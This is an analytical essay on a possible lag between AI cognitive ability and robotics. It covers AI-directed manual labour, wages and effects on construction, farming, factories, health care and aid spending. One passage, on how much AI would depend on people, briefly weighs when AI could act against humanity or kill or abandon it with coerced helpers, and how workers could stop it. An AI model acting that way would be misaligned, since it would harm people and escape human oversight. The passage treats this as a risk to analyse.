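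The tripling from better-run firms is based on research in which firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average. Some of that difference comes from better equipment, which AI could not quickly provide. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using two standard deviations instead of three, but equipment presumably still explains part of the difference at two. The gains from better firms and better workers also overlap, because well-run firms tend to hire and train better workers. When Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much AI could speed up the building of robot factories, they cut the combined gain from sixfold to between twofold and fourfold.

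Firms also take time to improve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to study American manufacturers that adopted AI. Productivity fell at first, as half-finished goods piled up and companies bought robots and shed workers. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. AI was far less capable then, but a better AI planner would still have to rearrange a working factory.

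America could double its number of manual workers only if many people changed jobs. If 34 percent of jobs are manual, just over half of all other workers would have to switch. With the broader figure of 44 percent, nearly four-fifths would have to, including many teachers and nurses whose present work is partly physical. In Rwanda, where 70 percent of workers already do manual jobs, moving everyone else into them would increase the number of manual workers by only 43 percent.

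New workers also need equipment. Bricklayers need little more than a trowel, but each additional lorry driver needs another lorry or has to use an existing one when it would otherwise be idle, such as at night. In Binder's model of American industry, running every plant round the clock raises the maximum growth rate by about 40 percent, which suggests that existing machines could produce roughly that much more. To increase output further, companies would have to build new machines.

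The table compares Davidson and Hadshar's figures with more cautious guesses.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious guess, first two years | Cautious guess, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 2.7 | 6 |

Even the lowest total would be an extraordinary boom. It would raise the limit that physical work puts on output, though by much less than a tenfold gain would. A tenfold rise is conceivable if the lag is long, but mostly because companies would have had time to build more machines.

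### Trials of AI guidance

Most randomised trials of AI at work have studied office jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives consultants, web developers and customer service agents as examples. Trials of manual work are fewer and mostly small, and their results range from no benefit to work done more than twice as fast.

The largest experiment took place in about 160 American grocery stores, according to INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026). Researchers randomly gave some of nearly 6,000 shoppers for the delivery company Instacart an AI tool that told them where to find products and how to reach them. Productivity rose by 3.16 percent, and refunds fell by 3.83 percent. Less experienced shoppers relied on the tool more but did not consistently do better, while experienced ones knew when to ignore it. This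 is the best evidence of what happens in an ordinary workplace, but it is a limited test of AI direction because the tool gave directions around a shop and did not supervise every movement.

The most impressive result comes from *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), which tested only nine people. A wearable assistant that recognised parts and guided workers through an assembly task cut the average time from 542 seconds to 219, and nobody made a critical assembly error while using it. A 2.5-fold speedup would more than justify Davidson and Hadshar's figure for better workers, but people can speed up a great deal on an unfamiliar task once someone shows them the steps. Someone who had assembled the same product for years would gain much less.

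*Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (2025) summarises earlier research on headsets that display instructions. Most studies found that people made fewer mistakes with the headsets, but some found that they worked faster and others found that they worked more slowly.

Health care has the most careful trials, because taking an ultrasound image of the heart is a manual skill that experts can grade. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that lent portable scanners to 38 doctors with no ultrasound training. Half the scanners had AI that displayed arrows showing how to move the probe. Two weeks later, the doctors who had used the AI produced better images and took 152 seconds to capture five views of the heart, compared with 266 seconds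 for the others. They took this test on a different scanner without the AI, so they had learned the skill, after using the guided scanner only about five times each.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an earlier study in which eight nurses who had never used ultrasound scanned 240 patients with AI guidance. Experts judged 98.8 percent of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. This result doesn't show that patients got a correct diagnosis or better treatment.

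Other ultrasound studies found less benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) tested 14 novices and 10 experienced doctors, and only the experienced group took better images with AI. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* found no immediate benefit for scans of the abdomen. Its software labelled organs and graded the image but did not give instructions for moving the probe, which beginners probably need more than grades.

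Chatbots have been a weak substitute for live guidance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 beginners through eight weeks of practical laboratory work. Of those with access to chatbots and the internet, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The chatbot group got further through the steps, and pooling all the tasks suggests they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, though the true effect could be zero. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners at manual work need to see it done.

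Mechanics already use AI to diagnose faults. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's AI. Car mechanics accounted for more than 10,000 conversations, on subjects such as testing components and rewiring, according to PPC Land. But nearly a third of heavily physical occupations showed no AI use. These figures do not measure whether the repairs went faster.

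In farming, Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) cites a survey in which 70 percent of users of an AI adviser called FarmerChat said they had applied its advice within 30 days. Digital Green develops the app, and applying advice does not necessarily increase harvests. Better evidence should come from two randomised trials. AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a trial in 600 Kenyan villages that will measure harvests and household income. Abate's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes the other, in 317 Ethiopian villages.

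Today's AI is also unreliable at watching people work. In a test in *Omni-Life* (2026), a person asked a real-time assistant to watch them assemble a toy vehicle and correct any mistakes. The assistant commented within the first second, then gave no warning when the person fitted the digger arm backwards. AI that matched people at nearly all cognitive work would presumably notice such a mistake, so these trials probably understate what AI direction could do while robots lag behind. The trials are evidence of large gains for beginners at well-defined tasks and much smaller gains for people who already know the work. The gains for beginners matter for office workers who change jobs.

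### What happens to wages

When AI can do cognitive work cheaply, manual work becomes scarcer by comparison, which tends to raise its pay. But AI also leaves office workers looking for other jobs, and their competition tends to lower manual pay. Kording and Marinescu (2025) modeled this situation in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. In their main simulation, wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over more cognitive tasks while machines and AI capacity stay fixed.

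A simplified version shows why. Suppose output is 3/(1/C + 1/M + 1/L), where C is cognitive work, M is machines and buildings, and L is manual work. All three inputs start at 1, so output starts at 1. Each input initially earns a third of income, close to the American split that Jones and Tonetti assume, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Half the workers have office jobs and half have manual jobs, at the same pay.

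A manual worker's wage is what one more worker would add to output. In this formula, the wage varies with the square of output per manual worker, so wages rise only if output grows faster than the number of manual workers. In the table, AI supplies unlimited cognitive work, and both output and wages start at 1.

| What else happens | Output | Manual wage |
|---|---|---|
| No office workers move to manual jobs | 1.5 | 2.25 |
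| Half of them move | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| All of them move | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| All move, and AI direction doubles what each person can do | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| The same, with four times as many machines | 6.0 | 4.50 |

If no former office workers move into manual work, they earn nothing, while manual workers earn more than twice as much as before. If they all move, wages return to their original level. Output doubles, but the whole gain goes to the owners of machines and buildings, whose income quadruples. Workers' share of income falls from two-thirds to one-third.

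In the short run, AI direction doubles the amount of manual work that relies on the same machines, and wages fall by 28 percent. They recover strongly once companies build enough machines, so Kording and Marinescu recommend investing in physical capital to protect wages.

Wages can fall much further if AI replaces office workers without being much more productive than they were. If AI only doubles the amount of cognitive work and all the office workers move into manual work, output rises by half and the manual wage drops by 44 percent. But when Kording and Marinescu assume that AI capacity doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the transition and then level off.

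Manual workers would do best if AI improved quickly, companies built machines quickly and office workers moved into manual jobs slowly. If the lag lasted 3 years, electricians could briefly earn a great deal, unless AI guidance let office workers learn the trade much faster than an apprenticeship does. If it lasted 30 years, far more people would move into manual jobs, but companies would also have decades to add machinery. Rwanda has fewer office workers to compete for manual jobs, but its manual workers have less machinery to use.

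Average wages also hide differences between trades. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine an AI tool that guides untrained people through aircraft maintenance using hard-hat cameras. The median American aircraft mechanic earns $79,000 a year, largely because the job requires special training and a federal certificate. If anyone who could follow directions could do the job, airlines would have no reason to pay that much, even if they hired more people. A different tool could help trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, which would make their training more valuable.

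Davidson and Hadshar also expect AI direction to narrow the pay gaps between workers. A labourer could gain from a tool that halves a mechanic's salary. The evidence so far is mixed, since the Instacart tool helped experienced shoppers most. Licensing rules would protect some trades for a while, because regulators may want someone qualified to sign off repairs.

Pay would also depend on which manual jobs people chose. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) finds that wage inequality grows when workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks, and that tasks with few workers hold back output. If most former office workers became delivery drivers, delivery pay would fall sharply, and homeowners would still wait months for a plumber.

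### How much AI would depend on people

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in an industry's dependence on people. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would cut output more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output because they only get in the way, as they now do in chess.

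Farming has not reached adequacy. Removing every tractor might cut harvests by more than 90 percent, but removing every farmer would cut them by 100 percent, because the tractors would go unused. Any industry that relied on AI-directed human labour would also produce nothing without its workers, however good the direction. AI research could go through all three stages much earlier. Cotra thinks it is already close to adequacy and could reach supremacy within a few years, while mines, power stations and chip plants still need people.

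If AI still needs people for physical work, it matters how many. In the debate, Cotra asked whether a few thousand people with cameras and earpieces might be enough to sustain an AI population. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, but later said he wasn't sure whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. The work is spread around the world and much of it can't be moved, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for one percent of its tasks still needs someone on site.

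Cotra and Lee were partly describing different situations. Cotra's figure of a few thousand people is for a time when they would work alongside millions of robots that did nearly everything, towards the end of the lag. For today, she guesses tens of millions, the same as Lee's first answer. While robots still can't do most manual work, the number seems much more likely to be in the millions or more than in the thousands.

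That dependence would give people some protection against AI that acted against their interests. AI that needed tens of millions of workers could not kill or abandon humanity without shutting down its own power stations. Cotra worries about the point when AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because it might then get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

An AI that needs millions of workers does not necessarily obey them. They can stop it only if they know what it is doing and can agree to refuse. Someone who follows one instruction at a time may not know what the finished product is for, and people who need their wages may carry on despite doubts. The AI's need for workers would protect people better if workers and their managers could see the whole plan, and if people independent of the AI could stop the work.

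Governments would also still need their citizens while robots lag. Binder argues that states have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. Full automation could let every government ignore its people, as a government that lives on oil money can. Until then, armies would still need people to repair vehicles and cities would still need them to fix water mains, so a general strike would remain a serious threat.

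Governments' need for workers' taxes could weaken sooner. In the wage example, workers' share of income halves if all the office workers move to manual jobs. A government would then get much more of its money from the owners of machines, even though every worker still had a job. Strikes would also be less effective if AI could guide replacements through the work on their first day. During a lag, manual workers would probably have more political power than office workers, but less than their importance to production suggests.

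### Working under constant observation

AI can only correct workers' movements if it watches them. Davidson and Hadshar warn that the gains in output might come with a loss of freedom, and Lee said he hoped people would not put up with being told exactly what to do. Many warehouse and delivery workers already take instructions from software, though, so people may well accept closer direction if the pay is good or they have few alternatives.

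Manual workers' freedom on the job, like their wages, depends on how scarce they are. If they are scarce, they can leave an employer who records every movement and find one who doesn't, but they can't easily refuse to be recorded if millions of former office workers are competing for the same jobs.

*From Seeing to Acting* (2026) points out that smart glasses used at work may create compliance records, which need accurate times and identities. Such a record could protect a worker by proving that the AI gave a wrong instruction, but an employer could also use it to count pauses, set a faster pace or choose whom to dismiss. Laws could limit how long companies keep these records and what they use them for, without preventing AI from giving advice.

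Recordings of manual work would also help to train robots. If one in a hundred of America's 57 million manual workers wore a camera for 2,000 hours a year, they would record more than a billion hours annually. That exceeds the 876 million hours in Goldberg's comparison between robots and language models, although ordinary video would not capture touch. AI-directed labour is useful because robots lag behind AI, and these recordings could shorten that lag. Acemoglu and colleagues propose intellectual property protection for workers' expertise, which could let workers charge for recordings that might eventually help robots replace them.

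## What a lag would mean for construction, farming, factories and health care

How much an industry gains from cheap cognitive work depends on what it spends its money on. House builders spend most of their money on materials and site labour, while hospitals spend most of theirs on staff. The gain also depends on which machines the industry already has. Car plants have used robots for decades, but most building work still needs people with hand tools.

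### What cheap design would do to the price of a house

The National Association of Home Builders, an American trade group, asked 41 builders to break down the price of a typical new house, which averaged $665,298 (Lynch, 2025, *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024*). The survey does not separate labour from materials, but *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) estimates that each makes up about half of construction costs. The table combines the two sources.

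| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | $211,000 | 32% |
| Site labour | $211,000 | 32% |
| Land, ready to build on | $91,000 | 14% |
| Builder's profit | $73,000 | 11% |
| Design, overhead, marketing and sales commission | $69,000 | 10% |
| Financing | $10,000 | 2% |

If AI made design, management and sales free and nothing else changed, the house would cost 10 percent less, or about $596,000. These builders' houses cost more than most, so the percentage is more useful than the dollar amount.

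The real saving could be larger because subcontractors have office costs too. Potter cites estimates that 100 square feet of house takes about 86.5 hours of labour, so this 2,647-square-foot house would take about 2,300 hours. That puts site labour at $92 an hour, far more than most building workers earn. The difference presumably covers things like insurance, vehicles, profit and office staff. If a fifth of the site labour cost were office work that AI could do, the total saving would rise to 17 percent.

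Higher pay on building sites could easily cancel out these savings. If site labour became a third more expensive, the house would cost as much as it did before AI. Builders are already short of workers. In January 2026, services for building American houses, such as framing and plumbing, cost 4.7 percent more than a year earlier, while goods cost 2.1 percent more, according to *Rising Construction Costs Indicate Long Road Back to Affordability* (Larsen, 2026). A lag could worsen the shortage by increasing demand for factories and power stations, or ease it if former office workers took up building.

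Robots would make a bigger difference than free design. If robots halved the cost of site labour and AI did the office work for free, the house would cost about 26 percent less. Housing might still be unaffordable in expensive cities. According to Chicago Booth, Potter and the economist Chad Syverson found that construction costs are probably not the main reason house prices have risen so much. Where planning rules limit the number of homes, cheaper building may mostly raise the price of land.

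### Why building has hardly become more productive

Between 1947 and 2010, output per hour grew 16-fold in American farming and almost ninefold in manufacturing, but only 1.1-fold in construction, according to a McKinsey estimate that Potter cites. The Richmond Fed reports that output per construction worker was more than 30 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. The decline may be partly measurement error, since a modern house has better insulation and stronger walls than one from the 1960s. But Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, think mismeasurement is probably not the only cause. They also found that builders have become less efficient at turning materials into buildings.

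Potter blames much of the stagnation on the nature of the work. Sites differ in shape, soil and rules, and the United States has about 20,000 authorities that issue building permits. Americans buy 15 million cars a year but only about a million new single-family houses, so there is less to gain from mass production. Making houses in factories has not helped much, because builders have to split them into sections, strengthen the sections for transport and join them on site.

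AI could help with some of this without any new robots. Construction drawings leave out many details, and subcontractors fill them in from habit and experience. A builder who wants to try a new method must therefore pay for extra design work and training, and risks going far over budget. AI could draw every joint, adapt the design to local rules and find where a pipe would run into a beam before anyone cuts either. It could also help public agencies that rely on expensive consultants. New York's Second Avenue Subway cost $2.5 billion a mile, compared with $327 million for a similar tunnel in Berlin. Potter attributes part of America's high transit costs to poor management of contractors.

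Better ideas would still have to satisfy regulators and compete on price. Rules allowing tall timber buildings took more than ten years to enter the model building code, and some states still use codes from 2012. Builders want a replacement for drywall (plasterboard), which is slow to install, but every alternative so far has been much more expensive. AI might invent a cheaper one, though drywall is already about as cheap per pound as any manufactured product.

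### Robots on building sites in 2026

Robots have made the most progress at digging. Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced in August that its excavators were working without operators on customers' sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada. The company fits sensors and a computer to an existing excavator in a day. A site manager sets the plan, and the machine digs. Operating an excavator is skilled work that typically takes people at least five years to master, but a robot doesn't need fingers to do it.

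Salar al Khafaji, who runs the Dutch bricklaying company Monumental, divides house building into preparing the ground, putting up the shell and finishing the inside. He says robot makers have concentrated on the ground, with few working on the shell and even fewer on finishing (Wessling, 2026, *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*). In the home builders' survey, excavation and foundations account for only 10 percent of construction costs, compared with 43 percent for plumbing, wiring, heating and interior finishes. So robots are furthest along where there is least to save, at least for houses, though roads and dams involve much more digging.

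*He sold his last company to Palantir* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Monumental had more than 150 robots on European building sites by July 2026. One robot lays bricks and mortar while two others bring supplies. The company charges for a finished wall, so contractors don't have to buy an unproven machine. An Australian rival, FBR, built a truck-mounted arm that can lay 360 blocks an hour but costs nearly $6 million. Monumental also uses ordinary bricks, which regulators have already approved. But shortly before one early job, the company learned that the bricks would be black, and it had to retrain its software because the cameras couldn't recognise them.

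Al Khafaji says the construction industry is still running small pilots with robots. In a survey of American contractors, the share using robots on building sites "in some capacity" rose from 29 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026, according to the trade magazine Contractor. Those figures make robots look much more common than they are, because they count any firm that tried one robot on one project.

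Robots will probably take longest to reach renovation, which, according to Potter, accounts for nearly half of American spending on residential construction. The pipes behind the walls differ from one old house to the next, whereas a new house can be designed with robots in mind.

### Grain, fruit and smallholdings

On a large grain farm, most of the money goes on land, seed, fertiliser and machinery. A combine harvester already does the work of many people with sickles, and tractors can steer themselves by satellite. Better robots would save such a farm little, except by repairing machines and clearing the occasional blockage. AI could save more by improving decisions, such as how much fertiliser to put on each part of a field, or by spotting a disease before it spreads.

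Fruit is different because people still pick much of it by hand. In the 2017 Census of Agriculture, wages and contract labour made up 12 percent of expenses on American farms overall but 39 percent on fruit and nut farms. If farm pay rose by half during a lag, costs would go up by about 6 percent on the average farm and 20 percent on a fruit or nut farm. The price of strawberries could therefore rise more than the price of bread.

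Plant breeders can sometimes make up for clumsy machines. In the 1960s, California growers of canning tomatoes switched from hand picking to mechanical harvesters within a few years. The harvester worked because breeders at the University of California, Davis, had developed a firm tomato that ripened all at once. AI skilled at genetics might help breeders do the same for other crops. This approach would work better for fruit that is made into jam than for fruit that shoppers inspect, and it would take longer in orchards, where new trees need years to bear fruit.

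The end of the lag might make little immediate difference to smallholders in poorer countries. Even the cheapest robot in the earlier cost estimates, at $5 for an hour of useful work, would cost $40 for an eight-hour day, many times a Rwandan farm labourer's daily wage. Tractors have been available for a century, yet many African farmers still work with hoes because their plots are small and credit is expensive.

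Advice can reach these farmers much sooner, since many already have phones. In a 2019 review in *Science*, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach pooled trials of phone advice to farmers in India and sub-Saharan Africa. The advice raised yields by about 4 percent and the odds of using recommended inputs, such as fertiliser, by 22 percent. For a family that grows $500 worth of crops a year, a 4 percent gain is worth $20. That is excellent value if the messages cost a dollar, but it would only slightly reduce the family's poverty.

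Most of those services were far simpler than an AI that can examine a photograph of a sick plant and answer questions in the farmer's language. The trials in Kenya and Ethiopia should show whether this kind of AI increases harvests. However, a farmer who already knows that fertiliser works may not be able to afford it, and advice won't change that.

Better seed may do more, because a farmer can plant it without learning much. Kyle Emerick and colleagues ran a randomised trial in India, published in 2016, in which some farmers received rice that survives flooding. With less fear of losing the crop, they planted more land, used more fertiliser and switched to a planting method that takes more labour. AI could help breeders find such varieties faster, but testing them would still take several growing seasons. In this case better seed increased the demand for manual work, which would help farm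 labourers during a lag.

### What "dark" factories still need people for

A dark factory can run with the lights off because it needs few or no people on the production floor. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc opened its first fully automated line in 2001, and by 2003 its plant near Mount Fuji could run unsupervised for up to a month while robots built about 50 other robots a day, according to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*. Most factories still don't run this way, which suggests that Fanuc's approach is hard to copy. Roland Berger's *The lights-out factory* (2026) describes such plants as an aspiration.

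Dark factories work best when a company makes huge numbers of nearly identical products. Xiaomi's phone factory in China makes 10 million phones a year and has automated 81 percent of its production line, but people still supervise and maintain the machines, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. AI could take over much of the supervision, but maintenance is harder to automate because someone has to reach into a jammed machine and feel which part is loose.

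Automation also saves less than might be expected, because factories spend so much on materials and parts. Chang'An's car factory in Chongqing has more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles and makes a car every minute. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the factory can produce cars at 20 percent lower cost than with traditional methods. That is a big advantage over rival carmakers, but it would be a modest saving for buyers. Prices would fall much further only if mining, steelmaking and parts manufacturing became cheaper too.

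AI can also improve factories that keep their existing machines. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) gives the example of measuring the metal in a machine's oil to predict when a bearing will fail, so that staff can replace it when it is worn but before it breaks. At Hyundai's plant in Singapore, where robots do about half of all tasks, robot dogs followed workers and photographed their work. AI compared the photos with a correct example and raised the alarm if something was wrong, according to Vedomosti.

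### Samsung's plan for 2030

Samsung's plan is a useful test of how quickly a rich, experienced manufacturer can automate further. Bloomberg reported that Samsung would automate its factories almost fully by 2030 and have AI do the work of shop-floor supervisors. Samsung (2026) was more cautious in its own February announcement. It said it would turn all its plants into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, using AI to manage quality, production and logistics. The company said it was introducing robots "progressively" and did not promise factories without workers.

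The AI half of this plan looks achievable by 2030, but the robot half looks very ambitious. Samsung intends to show its first humanoid to the public in January 2027, and an analyst quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Late to the race* (2026) expects serious testing on production lines to begin only that year. Samsung would then have about three years to move from testing the robots to using them in all of its more than 100 factories.

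Kris Hauser, who heads Samsung's robotics lab, says factory owners would laugh at a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time, because they need 99.99 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung Electronics plans to unveil first humanoid robot in January* (2026). At the pace of Xiaomi's phone factory, a robot would make about 270 mistakes a day at 99 percent and about three at 99.99 percent. AGIBOT's G2 robot met Hauser's standard in June 2026, achieving 99.99 percent over 64,828 operations on an electronics maker's production line, according to Vedomosti. But it did a single job for 64 hours, and Samsung would need the same reliability at thousands of different stations.

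Samsung will probably have some nearly dark factories by 2030, most likely new ones that mass-produce chips or phones. Its older plants will probably still need people to make repairs, switch between products and handle flexible parts such as cables. Clothing factories could need people for even longer, partly because workers in poorer countries sew for very low pay. Cloth also stretches and folds, so the edge of a sleeve can move while a robot is sewing it.

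### Finding a treatment and delivering it

Health care gains a lot from cognitive work, because discovering a drug or diagnosing an illness mostly means working out what is going on. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Most of the time in between went on testing the vaccine and preparing to make it. AI might have picked a better design or planned a faster trial, but researchers would still have had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease.

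Delivery took even longer. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. At first this was mainly because richer countries had bought most of the supply. Later, some countries had vaccine but too few staff and refrigerators to use it quickly.

Some treatments need far less labor than others. Patients can take pills themselves, so a lag in robotics would barely slow their use. Researchers can also redesign a treatment to need less work. Lenacapavir, which American regulators approved for preventing HIV in 2025, replaces daily pills with two injections a year. That adds a little work for nurses, but patients no longer have to remember a daily dose. If robots lag for decades, drug developers will have good reason to look for treatments that patients can manage at home.

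AI could also make treatment cheaper by doing paperwork. Administration makes up about 15 to 30 percent of American health spending, depending on the estimate, so the possible saving is larger than for a new house. But hospitals and insurers spend much of that money on disputes with each other over bills. If AI made these disputes easier for both sides, they might dispute more bills, which would reduce the saving.

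### Nurses, surgeons and vaccinators

Hospital nursing shows the limit most clearly. Suppose a nurse spends a quarter of each shift on records and AI takes over all of that work. The nurse then has a third more time for patients. This is a large gain, but AI can't repeat it the following year because the rest of the shift still involves washing, feeding and moving people. If two nurses take five minutes to turn an immobile patient every two hours, that adds up to two hours of nursing time a day. Hoists and special beds already help, but a general-purpose robot would have to be strong enough to lift an adult, gentle enough not to tear fragile skin, and safe if it lost its balance.

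Surgery may be easier to automate than nursing, even though surgeons train for much longer. Surgeons already operate through robot arms that they control from a console, so for many operations the hardware is good enough. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University had a robot do a 17-step part of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body. It succeeded every time without human help, though it was slower than a surgeon. A living patient bleeds, breathes and may have unusual anatomy, and regulators will want much more evidence than eight successful trials. But a surgeon's time is so expensive that a hospital might pay for a slow robot, whereas a slow robot would have to be very cheap to replace a care assistant. Nurses would still have to prepare the patient and look after them afterwards.

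Vaccination needs relatively few workers because each injection takes seconds. About 130 million babies are born each year. If each needed six visits, and a vaccinator saw 50 children a day for 200 days a year, about 78,000 vaccinators could see them all. Real programmes need many more people, because children are spread across remote villages and some parents need persuading. AI could find the children who have missed a dose and plan a nurse's route. Drones already help with transport, and have flown blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016. But someone still has to reach the village and give the injection. The main constraint is getting trained people to the right places, and a government can do that with more funding and motorbikes long before it can buy a robot nurse.

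### The four industries by length of lag

The table gives rough expectations for how each industry would change during the lag, assuming that specialised machines keep improving.

| Industry | 3 years | 10 to 15 years | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Design and management become very cheap, but a new house costs 10 to 17 percent less at best. Codes and habits barely change. | Robots do most digging and some bricklaying. People still do most plumbing, wiring and finishing, and their pay could cancel the savings. | Builders design new houses around the robots they have. Renovation still depends on people and becomes expensive compared with manufactured goods. |
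| Farming | Smallholders get better advice. Most new seed is still in field trials, and people still pick delicate fruit. | Better seed reaches many smallholders. Breeders adapt more crops to machines, and other fruit becomes more expensive if farm pay rises. | Machines pick most crops that breeders can adapt to them. Smallholders gain more from seed and ordinary tractors than from robots. |
| Factories | Existing plants waste less and break down less often. Few companies have time to rebuild before capable robots arrive. | Most new plants for phones, chips and cars are nearly dark. People still do repairs, cabling and sewing. | Fixed machines do nearly all repetitive work. A shortage of maintenance workers could limit how fast industry grows. |
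| Health care | Paperwork shrinks and diagnosis improves. Most drugs that AI discovers are still in trials. | Many new drugs reach patients, and robots may do some routine operations. Nurses remain scarce. | Pills and rare injections replace many hospital treatments. Caring for frail people takes up a growing share of health spending. |

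## Whether long-term spending on poverty, disease and climate still pays

Roads, clinics, schools and power grids cost a lot to build, and their benefits are spread over decades. If AI brings abundance within a few years, people will need most of the later benefits far less, and donors would do more good by funding something that helps sooner. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available), applies this argument to deworming. Donors hope that ridding children of intestinal worms will raise their earnings as adults, but the extra earnings would matter little if rapid growth had already made them rich.

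The argument works only if physical abundance reaches poor people soon. AI could design a water system for a village, but the system won't supply water until someone digs the trenches and lays the pipes. So the value of slow projects depends on how long robots lag behind AI and how long goods then take to reach the people who need them.

### How much of the benefit comes before abundance

Suppose a road would bring equal benefits in each of 30 years but becomes worthless once abundance arrives, which is the assumption most favourable to the argument against long-term spending. The road delivers 17 percent of its benefits if abundance arrives after 5 years, half if it arrives after 15, and all of them if it arrives after 30. A funder who thinks these three dates equally likely should expect the road to deliver about 56 percent of its benefits. It would still be worth building if its full 30-year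 benefits were at least 1.8 times its cost.

The table applies the same method to other projects. A reader of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, an essay from the research group Rethink Priorities, pointed out that malaria nets wear out after about three years. The dam takes ten years to build and then brings the same benefit each year for 30 years. The deworming row assumes that a child treated at eight earns more from age 18 to 58.

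| Project | Abundance after 5 years | After 15 years | After 30 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Road | 17% | 50% | 100% | 56% |
| Dam | 0% | 17% | 67% | 28% |
| Deworming | 0% | 13% | 50% | 21% |

The dam's benefits would have to be 3.6 times its cost to justify building it, and few dams could return that much. These estimates slightly overstate the losses for funders who already give less weight to distant benefits. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, the road keeps 63 percent of its value because its early years count for more.

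A child who survives because of a bed net can go on to enjoy whatever abundance follows, so the net is worth more if that abundance arrives early. The argument for quick spending therefore counts most against programmes that raise incomes slowly, and hardly at all against vaccines or bed nets.

Even funders who expect AI soon should put some money into slow projects. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, a 2022 model, gives an example in which fast programmes do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. The model assumes a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, and its best plan still divides the money between the two, partly because the best slow projects run out.

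### From full automation to abundance for the poor

Abundance would arrive some years after capable robots. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that the world could reach this within a decade or so of full automation. Tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings. If the first doubling takes four years, the second two, and each later one between 1.2 and 2.2, output reaches ten times today's level in eight or nine years.

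However, building more factories leaves less output for the things people use, such as houses. People now consume about four-fifths of output. If half of output were still going into new factories, total output would have to be 16 times today's to provide the same living standard, which would take another year or so.

The next table adds ten years to each length of lag and shows how much of each project's benefit would come before abundance.

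| Length of lag | Years until abundance | Road | Dam | Deworming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13 | 43% | 10% | 8% |
| 12 years | 22 | 73% | 40% | 30% |
| 30 years | 40 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Average | | 72% | 50% | 38% |

These figures assume that AI already matches people at nearly all cognitive work. It doesn't yet, so the true shares should be somewhat higher.

Poor people could be worse off in the first years of the boom, when Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive. A family in Kigali that wanted cement and roofing sheets would have to compete for them with robot factories abroad. Countries that export copper or cobalt would earn more, but their citizens might receive little of the money. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) points out that the Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's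 cobalt supply and is still among the poorest countries.

Binder's decade is also an estimate of what would be possible, and governments might not do it. World output already exceeds $10,000 per person a year, yet some people still live below the international extreme poverty line of $3 a day. The Rethink Priorities essay on timelines gives HIV as an example. Excellent treatments exist, but political changes in the United States removed much of the money and organisation that delivered them. The essay cites an estimate that such failures will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

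Sharing might become easier as the world got richer, because voters who resent paying for aid now might not notice the expense once it took a smaller share of output. Giving $1,000 a year to each of 800 million people would cost about 0.7 percent of world output today, but only 0.07 percent if the value of output grew tenfold.

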